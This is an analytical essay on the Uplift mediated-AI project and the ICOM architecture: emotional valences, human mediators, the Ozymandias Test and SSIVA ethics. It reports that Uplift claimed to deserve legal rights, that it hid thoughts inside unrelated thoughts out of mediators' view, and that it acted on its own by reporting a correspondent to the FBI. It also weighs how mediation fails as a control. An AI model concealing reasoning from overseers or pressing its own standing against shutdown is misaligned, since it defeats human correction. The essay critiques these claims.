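# Kyrtin Atreides on Uplift, a mediated artificial superintelligence built on the ICOM architecture

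## Who Kyrtin Atreides is and what the Uplift project was

Uplift was an experimental artificial intelligence system that the AGI Laboratory, a group of researchers and engineers, ran from mid-2019 to January 2022. Its software followed the Independent Core Observer Model (ICOM), a design by David J. Kelley in which numerical "emotions" determine what a program works on next. Human "mediators" reviewed and annotated the program's thoughts before it acted on them. Kelley calls this combination of software and people mediated artificial superintelligence, or mASI. Kyrtin Atreides, a researcher on the project, became one of its main public explainers. In *The Complex Chaos of Cognitive Biases and Emotional Observers* (2023), he called Uplift "the most advanced AI system by a very wide margin", nearly two years after it had stopped running. He also argued that a collective of such systems, each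 aligned with a different human culture or philosophy, is the only known way to solve the hardest form of the alignment problem (making an AI system's goals fit human values).

Almost everything on record about Uplift comes from the people who built it, including the standard for the "very wide margin". Atreides measured that margin from the project's own last demonstration, a policy report Uplift produced for a small country, not from a test also run on other systems.

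### Atreides and Kelley

Kelley designed the architecture and Atreides did much of the explaining, though the two have also written papers together. Kelley was already publishing on ICOM in 2016, the year the AGI Laboratory gives for its founding, and he recruited Atreides in 2018. Atreides recalls asking Kelley at the time whether the future system, if forced to choose, would allow human extinction or kill millions of people to prevent it. He writes that he joined because of Kelley's guess at the answer. He calls the question the "Ozymandias Test", presumably after the character in the comic *Watchmen* who kills millions to prevent a nuclear war, and he put it to Uplift in February 2021.

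Ethics has remained his main interest. An undated IAmTranshuman profile credits him with developing equations for teaching AI systems a computable form of ethics, intended to improve as a system's cognitive capacity grows. He also publicized the project through a series of blog posts about Uplift's activity, "What's Up with Uplift: Weekly Thoughts". He later cited these posts in his papers as the source for several things Uplift had done, so they also form a large part of the project's evidence.

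Outside his work on Uplift, Atreides writes about cognitive bias (systematic deviation from rational judgment) and government. He connects the two by arguing that people can handle only so much complexity and that biases are the shortcuts that let them cope. As the world grows more complex, people rely on these shortcuts more and their decisions get worse. Atreides calls this the trade-off between complexity and cognitive bias, and he set it out in "The Human Governance Problem" (2023), an article in the journal *Filozofia i Nauka*. He proposes pooling many perspectives, human and artificial, so that their errors offset one another.

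Pooling of this kind works only if the members err in different directions, because the group will have any bias they all share. Atreides concedes something close to this when he warns about groupthink, in which one perspective takes over and leaves the group less intelligent than its originator would have been alone. Part of his answer is to look for biases directly. He leads the Cognitive Bias Foundation, an open-source project that aims to flag every kind of bias automatically, and he wrote a paper with Kelley on software that detects bias in text. The bibliography *Kyrtin Atreides* lists the paper under 2024, in the journal *Cognitive Systems Research*. He says the software detected bias better than the average human.

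He is also a fierce critic of large language models such as GPT-4, which power chatbots and are trained on enormous amounts of text to predict the next word. He holds that they neither learn nor understand. He also thinks little of benchmarks, the standard tests AI developers use to compare their systems, and describes them as at best a shadow of the complexity they are meant to capture. Many AI researchers criticize benchmarks, but anyone who rejects them needs another way to show that one system is better than another. For Uplift, Atreides mostly offers the project's own demonstrations.

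### From the first ICOM papers to January 2022

ICOM is several years older than Uplift. In a 2016 paper, Mark Waser and Kelley described how to build a safe and moral motivational system into ICOM from a "seed". The seed is starting material with assigned emotional values, from which the system's memory grows, and it remained part of the design.

In 2018 Kelley proposed the mediated version, which kept ICOM but put people in the part that supplies context for each thought. In an abstract for the BICA Society's BICA*AI 2020 conference, the team explained that this keeps the system's thinking accessible, and slow enough for humans to oversee and understand. The team also wrote there that people help the system learn faster when they adjust the emotional values attached to a thought. Mediation was therefore meant to make the system both safer and more capable, which makes it harder to tell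 how much of Uplift's performance came from the software.

Uplift went online in mid-2019, running the seventh generation of ICOM. In the same year, Kelley and two colleagues presented the framework for a first study of the mediated design. The equipment was tiny by the standards of commercial AI. According to Atreides, the seed was less than one gigabyte, over 99% of it plain text, and cloud computing cost less than $200 a month. The team built this version so that it could not scale up, and it loaded at most 64 gigabytes into working memory at a time. Atreides, citing the project's blog, reports that its stored memory grew to more than 1.6 terabytes in fewer than 1,000 cycles of operation, though this growth is little evidence of how well Uplift used what it stored.

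The last milestone came in January 2022. The team told Uplift that it would be advising a small country and let it research the country, the region and the relevant subjects without their help. The result was a 13-page report with advice in about half a dozen areas, which Atreides lists among his references as "The Aruba Report". The AGI Laboratory then closed the project and began rebuilding the system, under the name Norn, in a form that could scale and work in real time.

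### Who wrote which paper

The project's papers are easy to confuse because their titles are long, the same few names recur, and publication dates fall a year after the conference. Papers from the 2019 and 2020 meetings are dated 2020 and 2021, respectively.

Kelley, Twyman and Dambrot wrote the framework for the first study in a paper whose title begins "Preliminary Mediated Artificial Superintelligence Study". Atreides did not co-write that paper, but he is credited on two others from the same 2019 meeting. One, written with Kelley, considers whether brain–computer interfaces and similar hardware could collect input from mediators. The other proposes a protocol for teaching mediated systems effective altruism, the movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to work out how to do the most good.

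Atreides and Kelley wrote "Methodologies and Milestones for the Development of an Ethical Seed", which Springer published in its proceedings of the 2020 meeting. It covers several methods for giving a human-like machine an ethical starting point, preliminary results from using one of them on Uplift, and examples of Uplift's responses. When Atreides cites the paper, he lists a third author, "Masi, U." This appears to be the system itself, with "Uplift mASI" written surname first. If so, the credit is good evidence of how Atreides and Kelley regarded Uplift, but no evidence of how much of the paper it produced.

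Atreides alone wrote "E-governance with Ethical Living Democracy", which appeared in the journal *Procedia Computer Science* in 2021. E-governance means conducting government through digital systems. In his later summary of the idea, a collective intelligence system would give each group influence in proportion to its share of the population. If voters split 50/40/10, each group would have that percentage of the influence, whereas a winner-takes-all election gives all of it to the largest group. He also suggested that software proxies could represent individual citizens.

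The same volume of the journal contains a paper with a very similar title, *E-governance Experimental Framework Using a Mediated Artificial Superintelligence (mASI) System Research Study* (2021), to which Atreides also contributed. This four-page paper lays out a plan for the AGI Laboratory to put a fixed set of questions to different groups, using different methods, and compare the quality of the answers. Because it only proposes an experiment, it should not be cited as a result.

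All of these papers came out of BICA, an annual conference on brain-inspired (earlier "biologically inspired") cognitive architectures. The BICA Society traces it to the Fall Symposia of the AAAI, the main American scientific association for artificial intelligence. Samsonovich (2020) edited the papers from the 2019 meeting, in Seattle, as *Biologically Inspired Cognitive Architectures 2019*, a volume of 79 chapters. The conference covers a wide range of topics. On the day that Atreides presented the ethical seed paper, other presentations covered brain imaging of people who stutter, friction in pneumatic cylinders and a program that plays Minecraft. The ICOM team had its own workshop within the day's final plenary session. Acceptance at the conference made the papers part of the scientific literature, but it does not mean that anyone outside the team had run or inspected Uplift.

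### The ideas behind the design

A cognitive architecture is a plan for a whole mind in software. Its designer specifies what kinds of memory the system has, how information moves between them and how the system chooses an action. Knowledge then accumulates inside that fixed structure. Soar and ACT-R are the best-known examples, and both began as attempts to model human thinking. The builders of a large language model instead specify a general-purpose network and a training method, and most of the internal organisation emerges from the data. ICOM-based systems can use language models, but Atreides describes their role as translation, in which the architecture first assembles the content and the language model then turns it into readable sentences.

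Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the long-standing goal of this line of research. Suleyman (2025), in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, draws the usual distinction between AGI, the point at which an AI can match human performance at all tasks, and superintelligence, which goes far beyond it. On that definition, "mediated artificial superintelligence" is a confusing name because it suggests a machine that outthinks humanity. It is better read as a name for the combined group of people and software, with the hope that the group will do better than any member could alone.

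That hope comes from research on collective intelligence, the ability of a group to solve problems together. Atreides relies on the work of Thomas Malone, Anita Woolley, David Engel and others. In a 2014 study they found that a group's collective intelligence depends on how well its members read other people's mental states, about equally whether the group meets online or face to face. Atreides adds that a single highly narcissistic member can spoil a group's performance. These findings about human groups give some reason to think that the choice of mediators would matter a great deal to a system like Uplift, but they don't show whether adding ICOM to a group of people makes the group any smarter.

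ICOM also borrows from three theories of mind. Two of these are the computational theory of mind and integrated information theory. According to the computational theory, thinking is a form of computation, so a suitable program could in principle think on any hardware that can run it. Neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory identifies consciousness with the degree to which a system's parts form a whole that carries more information than the parts do separately.

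The third, global workspace theory, matters most for what follows. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed it in the 1980s as an account of human consciousness. In his theory, most mental work happens unconsciously and in parallel, in many specialised processes that recognise faces, parse grammar, control balance and so on. These processes compete for access to a workspace that can hold very little at once. The process that wins broadcasts its content to all the others, and Baars identifies this broadcast with conscious experience. For instance, a guest at a noisy party may be unaware of a conversation across the room until someone there mentions her name. Her name then becomes available to memory, attention and speech all together, so she can turn round, wonder who is talking about her and ask.

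Atreides uses "global workspace" for the active memory of an ICOM system, where thoughts assembled at a lower level meet the system's current goals and interests. One cycle of Uplift might load an unrelated mix of an e-mail, some news items, a few concepts and a simulation. These items competed for the same limited memory, and the emotional values attached to one could change how the system handled the rest. This is a recognisable version of Baars's layout, although a program can share that layout without having the experience Baars set out to explain. ICOM adds the use of emotional values to settle the competition.

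## How ICOM uses emotional values to choose its thoughts

ICOM lets emotional values settle the competition between thoughts because of evidence from neurology. In *Critical Nature of Emotions in Artificial General Intelligence*, Kelley (2016) draws on the work of neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, whose brain-damaged patients lost the ability to feel emotions and, with it, the ability to make decisions. Kelley describes a patient who drove to the hospital on icy roads, calmly applying the rules for driving on ice while other drivers panicked and skidded. But when he was offered two dates for his next appointment, he spent half an hour listing the pros and cons of each, until someone told him which one to take.

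Kelley concludes that a human-like mind needs emotions to assign value. The cases suggest that a mind needs some way to assign value, but a program can do that with something much simpler than emotion. A chess program gives each position a single score and plays the move that leads to the best score. ICOM instead keeps several scores for each item, so the same item can be both attractive and frightening, and the system's recent history can change how much those scores count.

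### One cycle of thought

Suppose the system learns by e-mail that the company hosting its memory is about to close. The system stores the message as a node in its graph memory. The context engine, the part of ICOM that turns input into thoughts, then finds related nodes, such as the company, the sender and data storage, and joins them into a small graph. This "thought model" represents one possible thought, perhaps a plan to move the data elsewhere.

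The nodes come with emotional values (valences), which, according to Atreides, the memory stores for each node and for each of its "surfaces", where it connects to other nodes. For example, a system could link ice cream strongly to joy as a dessert but hardly at all as a dairy product. Many nodes in Uplift had ten or more surfaces, and the team saw some with over 1,500.

A search through that many links could go on indefinitely. Atreides writes that the emotional values prevent this by guiding where the system explores and when it stops. That is plausible as a rule of thumb, since a program can follow the links with the strongest relevant values and stop when the values become weak. But it could also miss an important fact that has little emotional value attached to it.

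The thought models now compete for the global workspace. Which ones win depends on how well their valences fit the system's current goals, interests and emotional state. A system that aims to preserve its memory would favor the e-mail about the hosting company over a sports story. Most of what Uplift loaded into the workspace was not a response to anyone. E-mail was the only outside prompt, and Uplift could decline to reply.

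Each thought in the workspace also changes the system's emotional state, so bad news about the hosting company might make the system more cautious about an unrelated policy question. Atreides acknowledges that this is a form of cognitive bias that people also have.

Finally, the system saves its new and revised thoughts to memory and may change its goals. The next cycle therefore starts with different memories, a different mood and possibly different goals. Atreides compares this to a demonstration from chaos theory in which simple rules determine each layer of a grid from the previous one, yet produce patterns that people can't predict. In ICOM, the rules also change. He defends this by arguing that humans have no hard-coded rules, so aligned human-like systems can't have them either. But humans are not reliably aligned with one another, and it is hard to know in advance whether a system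 that can revise its goals at every step can be trusted. Uplift relied heavily on its mediators to catch changes for the worse.

### Calculating an emotional state

Anyone building an ICOM system has to start with a list of emotions. Kelley's team first tried Gloria Willcox's "Feelings Wheel" (the project calls it the Wilcox model), which has 72 emotions by Atreides's count. Kelley found it too cumbersome and switched to the psychologist Robert Plutchik's model, which has eight basic emotions: joy, trust, fear, surprise, sadness, disgust, anger and anticipation. Each gets a decimal number, and combinations represent more complex emotions. Kelley notes the irony that Plutchik said emotions could not be modeled mathematically. The list can also include non-human emotions, and Atreides suggests adding one for when an online service the system needs is overloaded.

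The emotions have names such as "fear" for the programmers' benefit. Kelley writes that the names mean nothing to the system, which works only with the values and the relationships between them. A matrix (a table of numbers) sets how much each emotion strengthens or weakens the others. The system also keeps a running "conscious" emotional state that covers the short term and a "subconscious" one that covers the long term.

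A small example with only joy and fear shows how these parts could work together. The rule and all the numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose that each unit of fear reduces joy by 0.25, each unit of joy reduces fear by 0.5, and the e-mail about the hosting company carries a joy value of 0.2 and a fear value of 0.8. The matrix changes those values as follows:

- Joy: 0.2 − (0.25 × 0.8) = 0
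- Fear: 0.8 − (0.5 × 0.2) = 0.7

The system then moves its emotional states toward these results. Let the conscious state go half of the way and the subconscious state a tenth of the way:

| | Joy | Fear |
|---|---|---|
| Both states before the e-mail | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Conscious state afterward | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Subconscious state afterward | 0.54 | 0.16 |

The system's short-term (conscious) fear now exceeds its joy, while its long-term (subconscious) state has barely changed. A second identical e-mail would raise conscious fear to 0.55 but subconscious fear only to about 0.21.

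The matrix affects every thought that passes through the system, so a badly chosen number in it can do a lot of damage. Kelley warns that if the values are far enough off, the system's responses will be abnormal by human standards, and says such a system could be "mentally ill".

### The isolation studies

To find out how the matrix behaved, Kelley's team ran what it called isolation studies. In the first, on the "series 3" version of ICOM, the team gave the system input, withheld input for a time, and then gave it input it would register as pain. The conscious state reacted as expected, but the subconscious state seemed to enjoy the pain. The team spent six weeks working through the mathematics by hand and brought in outside psychology experts to help interpret the result. They concluded that, under the model, any input, even painful input, is better than none.

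The team repeated the study on series 4, which used the full Plutchik model. It ran 3.15 million cycles across 40 experiments. Twenty were controls that used random thought models, ten combined random input with isolation, and ten combined isolation with sensory input. Series 4 responded much as series 3 had. Kelley and Waser (2017) presented this line of work in *Human-like Emotional Responses in a Simplified Independent Core Observer Model System* at that year's BICA conference in Moscow.

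The studies compared ICOM with itself under different kinds of input, not with people. The team understandably found the result human-like, since long isolation distresses people too, but a comparison of human and ICOM reactions to simple English was still under way when Kelley wrote. The team had also worked out the series 3 result on paper, so it followed from the equations. Running millions of cycles confirms that the program carries out those equations, but not that human emotions work the same way.

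Kelley's team also used the studies to tune the matrix toward human norms, so any human-like reactions in later versions could come partly from that tuning. The studies measured emotional states rather than the quality of decisions. Damasio's patient could not choose between two dates, so the natural test of Kelley's argument would be whether ICOM chooses better with its emotional values than without them.

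### What the memory figures measure

Uplift's memory grew to more than 1.6 terabytes, an average of at least 1.6 gigabytes per cycle, although Atreides describes the growth as highly uneven, with phases of expansion, inspection and refinement. The system could load 64 gigabytes at a time, which by the end was no more than 4% of its memory, so its performance depended heavily on which part it picked.

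Database size is a poor measure of understanding, partly because ICOM's storage method uses so much space. In a node with 1,500 surfaces, each with eight emotional values, the emotions alone take up 96,000 bytes, excluding any content, if each value uses eight bytes, a common size for decimal numbers. With the 72 emotions of the Wilcox model, they would take up 864,000 bytes. The system also keeps the original text of its input and the simulations it builds. A program that only saved web pages would also grow quickly. To show that Uplift's understanding had grown, the team could have asked it the same questions early and late in its operation and had outsiders grade the answers without knowing which came first.

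Atreides makes a stronger claim about efficiency. He compares Uplift's seed and its cloud bill of under $200 a month with the tens of terabytes of text and the large clusters of chips used for some language models, and concludes that ICOM improves on both measures 10,000-fold. But Uplift later read material from the internet and took in contributions from its mediators, and its final memory was more than 1,600 times the size of the seed. A fair comparison of data would count everything it took in. The $200 covers cloud computing but not the mediators' time or what other organizations spent training the language models that Uplift used.

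### What the language models contributed

In Atreides's account, language models translate an ICOM system's thoughts into words by trial and error. To answer an e-mail, for example, the system decides on a structure and selects content for it from its graph memory. A language model then makes several attempts to put that content into words. The system grades each attempt on how closely it matches the intended meaning and uses one that scores well enough. If none does, it revises the material and tries again. Atreides says that the systems get better at this with relatively little practice, and that they could learn which language model suits which kind of thought, taking cost into account.

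Kelley gives language models a larger role. In a draft description of the system, he writes that neural-network services similar to GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020, help create the graph that goes to the mediators. The two accounts are compatible if Uplift used such services both to build thoughts from input and later to put finished thoughts into words, though the language models would then have done more than translate.

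The difference matters because a language model contains knowledge from the enormous amount of text it was trained on. If the model is used only at the end, and the grading works, then the ideas in Uplift's e-mails came from the graph memory and the people who had added to it. If the model also helps build the graph, some of those ideas may have come from its training text, and ICOM would have been selecting and combining them. That could still be useful, but it would be a much weaker demonstration of a new kind of mind. A record of where each node in a reply came from would show which is the case.

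The grading step raises a similar problem, because the system has to work out what a sentence means before it can check it against a graph. If it uses another language model to do that, language models are doing some of the interpreting as well as the writing.

### The Ozymandias Test

Atreides's most detailed example of ICOM reasoning is Uplift's answer to the Ozymandias Test, a choice between letting humanity go extinct and killing millions of people to prevent it. He posed the question on February 12, 2021. In the same message, he told Uplift the test's name, recounted his 2018 conversation with Kelley, and said he had joined because of Kelley's guess.

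He sent the message through the "Bypass", which let staff ask Uplift questions without mediation. It also skipped the usual call to a language model, so Uplift replied with only the labels of two graphs: "[no Kobayashi maru] [save the millions]".

In *Star Trek*, the Kobayashi Maru is a training exercise that cadets cannot win. James T. Kirk beats it by reprogramming the simulation. Atreides takes the reply to mean that Uplift saw the question as a trap, rejected both options and set out to find a third. He explains how it got there in five steps:

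1. Uplift stored the message as a node.
2. It recognized a question with two options, identified it as an ethical dilemma (a type it had met before), and linked it to Atreides and to the way he had asked.
3. It gathered nodes about ethics, Atreides and Kelley, including Kelley's moral theory, SSIVA. From these it built simulations of the dilemma and of the 2018 conversation.
4. It worked through the simulations, revising them as needed. Neither option was emotionally satisfying, but *Star Trek* offered a similar dilemma with a way out.
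5. It built two graphs for its reply and sent Atreides their labels.

The bypass makes this better evidence than a mediated answer, because no mediator could have added the *Star Trek* reference to the thought. Atreides also says that *Star Trek* had not come up before and that the team gave no hints. But the message gave the test a name that also belongs to a fictional character, and it implied that Kelley had expected an answer Atreides would admire. The bypass skipped the language model that normally wrote the reply, but if similar services helped build Uplift's graphs, as Kelley's draft suggests, they could have supplied the reference. People often call a no-win situation a Kobayashi Maru, so a language model would easily make the connection.

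The reply is also ambiguous. In the question, "the millions" are the people who would have to die to prevent extinction. Saving them could mean finding a third option, as Atreides believes, or refusing to kill them and letting extinction happen. His reading fits the *Star Trek* reference better, but Uplift never said what the third option was. Atreides criticizes GPT-4 for refusing to answer the same question, which he counts as choosing extinction, but Uplift did not pick either of the question's options.

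Almost any program that answers messages must do something like steps 1, 2 and 5. The interesting claims are in steps 3 and 4, where Uplift is supposed to have imagined the dilemma, found both outcomes unsatisfying and looked for another. Its six-word reply could have come from that process or from a simple association between "impossible choice" and "Kobayashi Maru". Readers could tell which from detailed logs of which simulations Uplift built, how the emotional values changed and when the *Star Trek* material entered its memory.

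Atreides writes that ICOM systems can log their intermediate steps, but that the team lacked the engineering resources to implement this fully in earlier systems. His account of steps 3 and 4 is therefore probably based at least partly on how the design is meant to work. He publishes a chart, made from the project's archive, that covers two consecutive cycles and some of the same subject matter. The chart sorts the thoughts into simplified categories and shows how they are related, but it is too coarse to confirm the reasoning he describes. Even without better logs, the team could have tested whether Uplift kept looking for a third option by asking the question several more times, in different words and without the name Ozymandias.

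## How human mediators shaped Uplift's thinking

Uplift answered the Ozymandias Test without its mediators, but it normally worked with them. Kelley first designed mediation as a training harness, a temporary tool that lets people teach a program while it runs. A new ICOM system has too little knowledge to judge what its input relates to or how to feel about it, so people supplied what was missing. Kelley then left the harness in place and treated the people as part of the system, which turned ICOM into mASI.

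Developers of language models also rely on human judgments, mostly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. These people don't review each answer the finished model gives, whereas Uplift's mediators kept working for as long as it ran. Atreides calls RLHF "a weak and shallow imitation" of the way people assign values to ICOM's seed, because the people working on the seed supply a complete set of eight emotional values. Eight values carry more information than a choice between two answers, but they only help if people assign them consistently. Two people could easily disagree about how much "anticipation" to assign to a sentence about bus timetables.

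### An e-mail's path through mediation

Suppose a town official e-mails Uplift to ask whether the town should replace its buses with subsidized taxis. (The example is invented, but the steps follow the project's design.) The context engine links the message to nodes about transport and public spending and produces a draft thought model. The draft goes into a queue, where several mediators see it.

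One mediator, who used to manage a bus company, adds the cost of ending the drivers' contracts early and gives the thought a fear value of 0.7. Another adds that few local taxis can carry a wheelchair and gives it 0.6. A third likes the plan and gives it 0.2. The system combines these contributions. A simple average would give the thought a fear value of 0.5. The system then accepts, revises or drops the thought, and a language model helps put any reply into words.

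In this description, mediators could give Uplift context and emotional values but could not order a particular reply, and the software made the final choice. But context can amount to an answer. If a mediator writes "keep the buses and run taxis only at night", attaches a lot of trust and joy to it, and the system adopts the idea, the mediator has done most of the thinking.

Eric Holloway made this objection in Mind Matters' *Can Uplift, a “Hive Mind” Chatbot, Solve Your Business Problems?* (2021). He calls Uplift "Soylent AI", after the 1973 film *Soylent Green*, because "the AI is really made out of people". He is not surprised that such a system writes more coherently than a fully automated one, since a person can steer it to the right part of its knowledge graph and perhaps adjust the reply. Holloway was responding to the project's publicity and found it "very hard to decipher" what Uplift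 was, so he guessed at the details. Mind Matters is also not a neutral source, because it belongs to a center that promotes human exceptionalism.

Still, his guess is close to the project's own description. Kelley could reply that mASI is supposed to be made partly of people, which is a fair defense of the combined system but not of the claim that the software has a mind of its own. Crediting the software with one would require comparing Uplift's work with and without mediators.

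### Pooled knowledge and individual bias

The project claims that mediation pools people's knowledge, corrects their individual biases and keeps the system safe. The first claim is the easiest to accept. Uplift's seed was tiny, and a former bus manager could add knowledge about buses that it lacked. Because the system saved its revised thoughts, it could use that knowledge again when someone else asked about transport. It would also keep the manager's mistakes unless a later mediator or the system itself corrected them.

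Correcting bias is harder, because the mediators may share the same biases. Suppose that each mediator's judgment is typically wrong by the same amount, σ, and that the correlation between any two mediators' errors is ρ. The typical error of the average of *n* mediators is then:

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

With ten mediators whose errors are unrelated (ρ = 0), the typical error falls to 32% of one person's. With a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to 74%, and no number of additional mediators could bring it below 71%. People willing to spend time helping to build a superintelligence probably share more opinions than people picked at random. A few mediators who disagreed with the project's outlook might have helped Uplift more than dozens who shared it.

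The project's other remedy is to filter out poor mediators. This makes sense for people who are careless or malicious, but the system needs a way to identify them. Suppose that four mediators give an investment offer a trust value of 0.8, while a fifth, who has seen the same fraud before, gives it 0.1. The average is 0.66. A filter that removes whoever disagrees with the group would raise it to 0.8 and make the system more likely to fall for the fraud. Scoring mediators on how their judgments turn out would be better. This is possible for investment offers, but moral questions often have no later result to score them against.

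### The control rod argument

In its safety argument, the project compares mediators to the control rods in a nuclear reactor. If the system starts to behave dangerously, the mediators walk away and its cognition stops. The comparison is slightly off, because inserting control rods stops a reactor and removing them speeds it up. Mediation is more like the dead man's switch on a train, which applies the brakes when the driver lets go.

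Either way, the argument requires that the system cannot think without its mediators. Uplift answered the Ozymandias Test through the bypass, which shows that it could. Atreides also writes that such a system can go back and forth over a question for as many cycles as it "wants". Nothing suggests that Uplift ever opened the bypass itself, but the bypass means that the need for mediators was a restriction the team had placed on the software and could lift.

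Atreides was more ambiguous later, writing in 2023 that ICOM systems grow, learn and "think" "independent of human interaction". He was contrasting them with chatbots that wait for a prompt, so he may only have meant that Uplift chose its own subjects and mediators still reviewed the results, which would be compatible with the control rod argument. His account of the final policy report is harder to reconcile with that argument. He says Uplift researched the report "independent of our team's intervention" while the team monitored it closely. Either mediators reviewed that research, in which case it was less independent than he suggests, or Uplift carried out its most ambitious task without its main safety mechanism.

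Mediators also may have been unable to see all of Uplift's thoughts. Atreides lists as achievements several abilities that he reports Uplift developed without anyone planning them, including some control over its emotions and the ability to deliberately embed thoughts within other, unrelated thoughts. The second is alarming for a mediator, because someone reviewing a thought about bus timetables can't object to an unrelated thought hidden inside it, or know that it is time to walk away.

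Finally, people have to be willing to stop using the system. The AGI Laboratory closed Uplift in 2022, but Uplift was a small research system and easy to give up. A government that relied on a system like it for its daily business would find stopping much harder.

### When the system outpaces its mediators

Mediation also slows the system down to human speed, which the team counted as a safety feature. But Atreides expects scalable ICOM systems to handle thousands of times as much information as people can. At a thousand times human capacity, one mediator would need almost three years to go through what the system had considered in a day. The operators would have to hire a thousand mediators, check only a sample of thoughts, or let the system summarize its own thinking for them. Competitors that skipped mediation would be faster and cheaper.

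According to Atreides, the next generation of ICOM, the eighth, can extend its own abilities while running, without its developers recompiling or redeploying it. Mediators who had learned to judge one version could end up working with a quite different one.

Atreides proposes letting systems grow in tiers. A system would run on fixed hardware until it passed a set of tests, then move to the next size. If it failed, its operators could give it "tailored education" and test it again. They could also erase its memory of the tests so that it couldn't simply learn the answers. This is a sensible way to replace reviewing every thought with occasional tests that people have time to conduct.

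But a system's good behavior at one size is imperfect evidence of how it will behave at the next, especially if it acquires abilities nobody planned. Atreides also says that a realistic version of the scheme would need help from the systems themselves. At least one of them would therefore have to be trustworthy before the tests could show that any of them were.

### SSIVA and the ethical seed

The system's existing values matter more when the mediators can check less. Uplift's moral starting point was Kelley's ethical theory, the Sapient and Sentient Intelligence Value Argument (SSIVA). Kelley reasons that nothing has value unless some intelligence values it, so the intelligences that can assign value matter most. He concludes that all fully sapient and sentient beings, meaning those that can both reason and feel, have equal moral worth, whether their minds run on brains or computers.

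Atreides describes SSIVA as the team's "testable basis for alignment to an arbitrary moral construct". In other words, the team wanted to test whether an ICOM system could adopt a moral theory its builders had chosen, and they could have used a different theory. The values in the seed were starting points that Uplift could revise.

SSIVA was an odd choice for a system whose safety depended on people being able to stop it. If Uplift counted as sapient and sentient, then under SSIVA it had the same moral worth as the people who might walk away, and therefore a reason to object. Holloway quotes the project's blog as reporting that Uplift had "recently stated that they deserve legal rights". A program that starts from the premise that sentient software is equal to people could be expected to say this whether or not it feels anything, so the statement is evidence of what was in the seed, not of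 sentience.

The ethical seed paper that Atreides and Kelley presented in 2020 describes how this starting point worked out over Uplift's first year. Atreides says that Uplift set personal boundaries with strangers who wrote to it, stopped corresponding with several he calls trolls or mentally unstable, and reported one of them to the FBI. He presents these as Uplift's independent decisions.

They may have been, but e-mails normally went through mediation, and most mediators would attach strong negative values to an abusive message. The episode therefore doesn't show whether the ethics were Uplift's or the mediators'. A better test would be to have the mediators recommend something that conflicts with SSIVA and see whether the system refuses. A mistaken report to the police can do serious harm, so it also matters a great deal whether a person approved the report first.

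### From one aligned system to a collective

Even a perfect SSIVA system would be aligned only with people who accept SSIVA. Atreides therefore has a larger plan, which starts from how people form concepts. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein pointed out that no definition of "game" covers chess, football and solitaire while excluding everything that isn't a game. Atreides infers that programmers can't capture human categories in logical rules. People use emotions and experience to apply these categories, so he thinks an aligned system must have human-like emotions and form concepts much as people do. He argues that a system without these abilities is misaligned by design and that more data won't help.

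Wittgenstein's example is a good argument against long lists of rules, but language models don't work from such lists either, and they use the word "game" well. Atreides replies that the models only parrot people and don't grasp the concept. Even if he is right, understanding what people mean by cruelty is different from opposing it, since plenty of cruel people have normal emotions and know what the word means.

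Human-like emotions could also bring human faults, such as panic, grudges and favoritism. Atreides partly agrees. He says an aligned system has to recognize the biases of the people it serves, but that its own biases can be much weaker and it could audit its thoughts for them. But he also regards a culture's biases as part of its perspective, which the system is supposed to share. Someone would have to decide which biases to correct and which to respect, and two cultures are unlikely to agree.

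The next part of the plan, which Atreides calls local alignment, is to build many systems and align each with one culture or philosophy. This has the real advantage of not requiring a single set of values for everyone, but someone has to say what each culture's values are. For example, a system aligned with Catholicism would give very different advice about contraception depending on whether it followed the bishops or the average Catholic. Whoever picks the seed material and the mediators makes that choice. For Uplift, this was the AGI Laboratory, and Atreides does not set out a procedure for anyone else to follow.

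The local systems then join a collective, where they are supposed to settle their differences. Atreides expects them to do this better than people because they can share their memories and emotional states directly and without loss. This would help with misunderstandings, but people who understand each other completely can still disagree about abortion. He also says that "any arbitrary philosophy, religion, culture, or other moral system" could join, which would include those that want to persecute other members.

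Atreides compares the collective's solutions to a rope bridge across a chasm, which neither side could build alone. This fits some disputes. For example, two groups that want different things from a budget can often find a deal that both prefer to a fight. In other disputes, the middle position is worse for everyone, or one side is wrong. If one system gives slavery a value of −1 and another gives it +1, averaging them to zero doesn't make slavery morally neutral.

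### Ethical Living Democracy

In "E-governance with Ethical Living Democracy", Atreides applies the same idea to government. Under his proportional rule, groups that make up 50, 40 and 10 percent of the population have 50, 40 and 10 percent of the influence. He blames winner-takes-all elections for swings of power between parties, in which each new government adds policies that don't fit with the last one's. With proportional influence, if the two larger groups traded places, each one's influence would change by only ten percentage points.

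Many Western democracies already do something similar. Germany and the Netherlands give parties seats roughly in proportion to their votes, and the parties usually govern in coalitions. Their experience is relevant because a share of the votes is not the same as a share of the influence. Suppose Atreides's three groups have to make a yes-or-no decision that needs more than half of the total weight:

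| Groups in favor | Combined weight | Passes? |
|---|---|---|
| 50% group alone | 50 | No |
| 40% and 10% groups | 50 | No |
| 50% and 10% groups | 60 | Yes |
| 50% and 40% groups | 90 | Yes |

Nothing passes without the largest group, which can pass anything with the support of either of the other two. The 40% group and the 10% group therefore have equal power.

The collective could avoid this by averaging how strongly each group feels instead of counting votes. Suppose the 50% and 10% groups mildly favor a proposal, at +0.4, and the 40% group strongly opposes it, at −0.9. The average, weighted by group size, is −0.12, so the proposal fails although 60% of the population supports it. This protects minorities who care strongly, but it also rewards any group that exaggerates. A system that reads emotional values directly might detect the exaggeration, unless the group had trained its own system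 to feel strongly about everything.

Atreides proposes a software proxy for each citizen. This is his best answer to who speaks for a culture, since citizens would no longer need anyone else to speak for them. A proxy could study every proposal, which no voter has time to do. But it would have to keep up with changes in its owner's views, and a detailed model of how every citizen thinks would be very dangerous in the hands of a government looking for its opponents.

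The project's promotional material, quoted by Mind Matters, also proposes a superintelligent "hive" mind as the centerpiece of corporate decision-making. In a company, the proportional rule would also require deciding whom to count, because counting employees, shareholders or customers would divide the influence very differently.

SSIVA raises a similar difficulty for governments. If sentient programs have the same moral worth as people, they have a strong claim to be counted as part of the population. But anyone with enough computers can copy a program, so a rich group could quickly multiply its share of the population. Limiting the vote to proxies of living citizens would prevent this, but it would deny a vote to beings that are equals under SSIVA.

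## What the 2019 study and later demonstrations showed

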